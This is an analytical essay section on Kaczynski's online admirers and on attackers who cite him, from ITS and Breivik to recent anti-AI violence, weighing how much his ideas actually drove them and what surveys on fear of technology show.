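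The editors hope that people who share Kaczynski's politics or his troubles will come to read the writings, and that the criticism and company they find there will change their minds. Some readers probably do change their minds. But the editors believe that a man later imprisoned for preparing terrorist attacks had joined their chat server. He posted a few video clips about Kaczynski but never took part in a discussion, so they had no chance to argue with him.

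## Online admirers, and attackers who cite him

Most of Kaczynski's admirers today belong to no organisation. They know him as "Uncle Ted" from jokes, edited pictures and short videos, and many have probably read little of the manifesto beyond its first line. Far fewer have planned or carried out violence after reading him, and they took very different ideas from him.

### The "Uncle Ted" jokes

The journalist Rosie Gray (2022) described an online community of "Ted-pilled" admirers who treat Kaczynski as a prophet of the world Silicon Valley has made. She found them among right-wingers on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and among "anti-woke" leftists on Reddit. They often joke by applying the manifesto's opening line, about the Industrial Revolution and its consequences, to whatever annoys them. Christ (2021) reported in *Why Right-Wing Extremists Love the Unabomber* that the line had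 already spread from far-right sites to YouTube and TikTok.

Gray thinks Kaczynski appeals to young people because they have been surrounded by screens since childhood and feel that something is wrong. She says people are infuriated by things like a talking self-checkout machine, an advertisement that won't close and an email about stolen personal data. These annoyances are small, but they involve the loss of control that Kaczynski complained about. Joking about him lets people express their anger without proposing anything. A Netflix documentary, a television drama and a feature film had also made him familiar to people born after his arrest.

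Some admirers identify with Kaczynski himself. Gray connects his popularity with the number of isolated, jobless young men who live mostly online. On a forum for "incels", men who resent being unable to find a sexual partner, one user called him "one of our brethren". The comparison has some basis. A psychiatric report for the court in 1998 recorded that at 45 Kaczynski, who had already killed Hugh Scrutton, asked a psychologist in Montana to help him learn how to form a relationship.

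This following is easy to overestimate. Kaczynski was a minor subject even on 4chan's politics board. Christ searched the board's archives for his name and got 17,214 results, but users write roughly 100,000 posts there a day.

Gray found that Kaczynski's fans either enjoyed the offence his murders caused or treated the murders as regrettable but secondary. One Reddit user wished Kaczynski had published the manifesto without killing anyone, because "then we could openly endorse it". Gray replies that without the murders such fans would never have heard of Kaczynski.

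It can be hard to tell whether online praise of Kaczynski is a joke or a sign of commitment. Ecofascists on Telegram, a messaging app, wish him a happy birthday. When he was 80, according to ICCT, one of them added that it would be perfect "if you could get 8 more". A stranger would read this as a wish for a long life, but neo-Nazis would see a salute, because they use 88 as a code for "Heil Hitler" (H is the eighth letter of the alphabet). The author could deny intending the salute. Nor can anyone tell from a picture of Kaczynski with a slogan whether it comes from a bored student, someone who accepts his critique and hates what he did, or someone who hopes for more bombs.

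Gray's article appeared two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and does not mention AI. By 2026, AI had become a main target of people who hate technology. In *A Silent Escalation*, the terrorism researcher Mauro Lubrano (2026) says this is partly because AI affects people's livelihoods, their sense of who they are and their fears for human survival all at once. Admirers could now point to Kaczynski's passage on machines, which is more specific than a general dislike of screens. But the jokes were well established before most people had used a chatbot, so AI can't explain how he became popular online.

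### Acting on his programme

Some attackers who mention Kaczynski have acted on his programme, others have copied his words for a different cause, and others had merely read him. His ideas have much more to do with the violence in some of these cases than in others, so the label "inspired by the Unabomber" does not fit every attacker who mentions him.

The Mexican group Individualidades Tendiendo a lo Salvaje (roughly, Individualists Tending towards the Wild), or ITS, came closest to continuing Kaczynski's campaign. Fleming, quoted by UnHerd, writes that it "picked up where Kaczynski left off". ITS began sending bombs to scientists in April 2011, and that August one of its bombs injured two professors near Mexico City, Armando Herrera Corral and Alejandro Aceves López. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) also attributes to ITS the killing of a scientist in Mexico in 2011 and a parcel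 bomb sent in 2017 to the home of Óscar Landerretche, the head of Chile's state copper company.

ITS has claimed 48 attacks in all, though Lubrano finds it has become less active in recent years. It may not have carried out every attack it claims. In 2017 it claimed to have killed Lesvy Berlín Osorio, a young woman found dead on a university campus in Mexico City, but a court later convicted her boyfriend.

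At first ITS wrote in Kaczynski's terms and attacked the kinds of people he had attacked. It later broke with him because it no longer believed in revolution. In *Stop the Machines*, Lubrano (2025) classes ITS's outlook as eco-extremism. Eco-extremists expect industrial civilisation to destroy itself and say they are not trying to build a better future. They approve of indiscriminate violence and see their attacks as nature's revenge on the "hypercivilised", a word that could cover almost anyone who lives in a modern city.

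Jacobi, too, had come to think that Kaczynski's revolution was hopeless, and he dropped the plan for that reason. ITS also dropped the plan but continued the violence, giving up even Kaczynski's weak justification that his killings would help to free people.

In 2024 a British jury convicted Jacob Graham, a young man from Liverpool who idolised Kaczynski, of preparing acts of terrorism. Police had arrested him before he hurt anyone.

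On 3 April 2026 Italian police arrested a 26-year-old man on suspicion of preparing terrorist acts inspired by Kaczynski. According to Lubrano, the suspect ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers and allegedly used it to spread violent material and encourage attacks. The number of followers does not show how many people wanted violence, since people also follow accounts out of curiosity or for the jokes. Lubrano describes the suspect's beliefs as anarcho-primitivist, which would link him to Zerzan as much as to Kaczynski. The allegations in the case, which is in Rome, were still unproved when Lubrano wrote about it again in June.

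### Copying his words for another cause

Anders Breivik was convicted of murdering 77 people in Norway on 22 July 2011, most of them at a Labour Party youth summer camp. He had copied parts of Kaczynski's manifesto into his own, and Christ notes that he replaced words such as "leftism" with words such as "multiculturalism". The man who pleaded guilty to murdering ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022 also quoted Kaczynski's attacks on leftists.

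Breivik's substitution kept Kaczynski's insults but dropped the main reason for them. Kaczynski distrusted leftists largely because he thought they would take over any movement against technology and then use technology for their own ends. Breivik wanted to drive Muslims out of Europe, which did not require giving up technology.

Both killers belonged to a tradition that already had its own enemies, so they would probably have chosen the same victims even if Kaczynski had never written anything. Christ's comparison supports this. She found that far-right attackers who wrote about the environment attacked the same kinds of people and places as those who did not, and left alone the sites most closely associated with industry.

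There are some exceptions. ICCT describes the Green Brigade, the tiny ecofascist wing of a neo-Nazi network, which was responsible for an arson attack on a Swedish mink farm in 2020 and used Kaczynski's image in its propaganda. People have also attacked mobile phone masts in several countries, and Lubrano links some of these attacks to the far right. But many of those who burned masts in 2020 believed a false rumour, unrelated to Kaczynski, that 5G signals spread Covid.

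### Why ecofascists want him

Ecofascists value nature mainly as the home of a supposedly superior race, and many blame environmental damage on immigration and on population growth in poor countries. Kaczynski called himself their "adversary" and called Nazism a "kook ideology". According to ICCT, he accused ecofascists of reading him selectively and rejected their racism. He encouraged people of different races and cultures to mix, though he presented this as revolutionary strategy.

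They have claimed him anyway, and the Greek fascist party Golden Dawn translated the manifesto in 2018. He appeals to them partly because he attacks modern life without mentioning race, which lets racists add their own racial claims. For example, he wrote that technological society has to weaken families and local communities, and Christ explains that white supremacists apply this to white communities. They also reinterpret his idea of wild nature. Kaczynski meant nature that nobody manages, but ecofascists see nature as a hierarchy in which the strong rule the weak, so they expect the end of industry to restore that hierarchy.

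They also like his contempt for the left and admire him for withdrawing from society and fighting it. ICCT reports that neo-Nazis on Telegram honour him as a "saint" alongside Breivik and Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a government building in Oklahoma City in 1995. People who want him mainly as a symbol care little about what he said his aims were.

A document that Christ found on 4chan shows how admirers fit Kaczynski into existing hatreds. It addresses readers who think that Jews, Black people and diversity are the real problem. It says that "nobody is denying" that these are harmful, but that industrial society is much worse. Someone persuaded by this would come to oppose technology without giving up any of his racism.

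Kaczynski's theory gives ecofascists no reason to expect the white state they hope a collapse will make possible. He held that nobody can design a new society and make it work as planned, so nobody who accepted his principles of history could promise a white state or any other kind. A state that sorted people by race would also need officials, records and guarded borders, and Kaczynski wanted to destroy large organisations of that sort.

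However, they have read him correctly on strategy. Many violent neo-Nazis are accelerationists, who try to worsen social conflicts in the hope of bringing on a collapse. Kaczynski despised fascists, but his advice suits them. ICCT quotes him recommending that revolutionaries increase tensions until society starts to break down, instead of trying to persuade a majority.

### Having read him

Police arrested Luigi Mangione in December 2024 for the murder of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, and he pleaded not guilty. Reporters soon found a review of Kaczynski's manifesto that Mangione had posted online early that year. He gave it four stars out of five and thought many of its predictions had come true. He wrote that Kaczynski was a violent man, "rightfully imprisoned", who had maimed innocent people. But he also called Kaczynski an extreme political revolutionary,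 and he quoted with interest a stranger's comment that defended violence where peaceful means have failed.

In 2025 Manhattan prosecutors published extracts from a notebook that they attribute to Mangione. Its author complains that Kaczynski bombed innocent people indiscriminately and so gave the public a reason to dismiss his ideas. If the notebook is Mangione's and the murder charge is true, he objected to Kaczynski's choice of victims more than to killing for a cause.

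Even then, it would be misleading to call the murder an application of Kaczynski's ideas. He wanted to end industrial technology, and killing the head of an insurance company does nothing towards that. Americans can also be angry about health insurance without having a theory of technology. Many people have read the manifesto, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone.

The best-known attack on an AI executive has even less to do with Kaczynski. On 10 April 2026 a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was not hurt. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama. Lubrano reports that Moreno-Gama had earlier suggested "Luigi'ing" chief executives and that he allegedly wrote a manifesto about the danger AI poses to human existence. Lubrano's account links him with Mangione and with fear of AI, but not with Kaczynski. Someone could still trace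 a line from Kaczynski through Mangione to Moreno-Gama, but it would preserve hardly any of Kaczynski's theory.

### Whether he is the forefather

In *Stop the Machines*, Lubrano identifies three currents of violent opposition to technology. The last column of the table compares each with Kaczynski's own views.

| Current | Objection to technology | Hope for the future | Where Kaczynski differed |
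|---|---|---|---|
| Insurrectionary anarchism | Elites use it to build a "prison-society" | Freedom from the state and capitalism | He did not think capitalism was the cause |
| Eco-extremism | It is at war with wild nature | None, only revenge | He wanted a revolution that would free people |
| Ecofascism | It separates a people from its land and weakens the white race | A racially pure nation | He rejected racism and nationalism |

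Lubrano finds four beliefs in all three currents: technology forms a single "megamachine" that no one can reform, people must defend nature and humanity against it, a catastrophe is close, and individuals and small groups should therefore hasten the collapse without waiting for leaders. Some currents are much deadlier than others. Anarchists mostly avoid killing people, while ecofascists share the far right's readiness for mass murder.

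Lubrano thinks Kaczynski has influenced all three currents. Jordyn Abrams's analysis for GNET, *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), calls him the "ideological forefather" of modern anti-technology extremism. That is a fair description of his relation to ITS in its early years, but it is less convincing for the other currents, because people can get the idea of a megamachine elsewhere. Mumford popularized the word in the 1960s, and Kaczynski had not read Mumford when he wrote the manifesto.

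The reasons attackers give also point to sources other than Kaczynski. Anarchist cells that claimed sabotage in Europe in 2025 and 2026 complained about surveillance, weapons research and fossil fuels, according to Lubrano. Anarchists have long objected to states and armies independently of Kaczynski. HSToday describes an earlier generation of radical environmentalists who opposed technology mainly to protect ecosystems and also campaigned against animal cruelty and patriarchy. Their movement peaked in the 1990s and shrank in the United States after the government cracked down on domestic terrorism in the 2000s.

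In the GNET analysis, Abrams separates extremists whose whole aim concerns technology from those who add hostility to technology to some other cause. The distinction is helpful because it puts Breivik and ITS in different groups. But her first group includes both people who want to destroy all industry, as Kaczynski did, and people who want to destroy only AI.

In *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti tech violence*, Abrams argues that hostility to technology used to be one part of other violent ideologies, but that the rapid development of AI, together with alarming talk about it, has now led to violence against technology itself. She wants the leaders of AI companies to be open about the risks but to avoid "doomerism". This is sensible advice for anyone who exaggerates, but it doesn't much help a researcher who has looked at the evidence and sincerely believes that AI could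 kill everyone, because they can't say so without alarming people.

Tech Policy Press' *To mitigate anti tech violence strengthen democracy* describes the violence as accelerating, and Lubrano also sees an escalation. They may be right, but Lubrano points out that there is no comprehensive database of attacks on technology, and that researchers have often put such attacks in other categories. Many have classed Kaczynski as an environmentalist, a label Fleming rejects. Without a full count, the evidence for an increase is mostly a list of recent incidents, and journalists report more of these once the subject is in the news.

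### Fear of technology and support for violence

In 2026 the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence* published a survey study of American adults. GNET quotes its finding of "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence". People who were more afraid of technology tended to be more willing to say that political violence could be justified.

This does not show that the fear causes the support, because loneliness or distrust might make someone both fear machines and approve of violence. Researchers writing in DC Journal reported that lonely people and people hostile to the establishment tended to think worse of technology. Their study included an experiment with 1,350 participants. They also found that most people's attitudes were somewhere in the middle, and that a person's general attitude to technology predicted views on policies such as regulating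 AI better than party loyalty did, so evidently much of the hostility to technology goes into ordinary politics.

Saying that violence is justified is also very different from committing it. Sean Westwood and colleagues showed in 2022 that surveys can greatly overstate support for political violence, because some people answer carelessly and others interpret vague questions in their own way. A survey about fear of technology also doesn't measure Kaczynski's influence, since most people who fear AI have presumably never read him.

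GNET notes that public opinion of AI has been getting worse. Yet *Support for political violence drops across the board* (Dolan, 2026) reports a survey which found that Americans, whatever their politics, had become less supportive of political violence before the 2026 midterm elections. If fear of technology were a powerful cause of support for violence, we would expect the two to rise together. Other influences could have hidden an effect of fear, so these trends do not disprove a link, but they suggest that growing worry about AI need not make a country more violent.

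Police therefore can't learn much from knowing that someone fears technology or likes jokes about Kaczynski. Suppose ten of the 200,000 followers of an account like the one in the Rome case are dangerous. Officers who investigated every follower would look into almost 20,000 harmless people for each dangerous one. They would do better to look for threats and preparations for an attack.

Lubrano agrees with the Lowy Institute that governments should not treat lawful critics as extremists. The institute counts even Anti-Tech Resistance, which it says has renamed itself Anti-Tech Revolution, among the lawful groups. Tech Policy Press warns that American law enforcement has begun to monitor local opposition. Objecting to a data centre's demand for water or electricity does not give a resident anything in common with Kaczynski. If the police treat her as a suspect, she has less reason to think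 planning meetings are worth attending.
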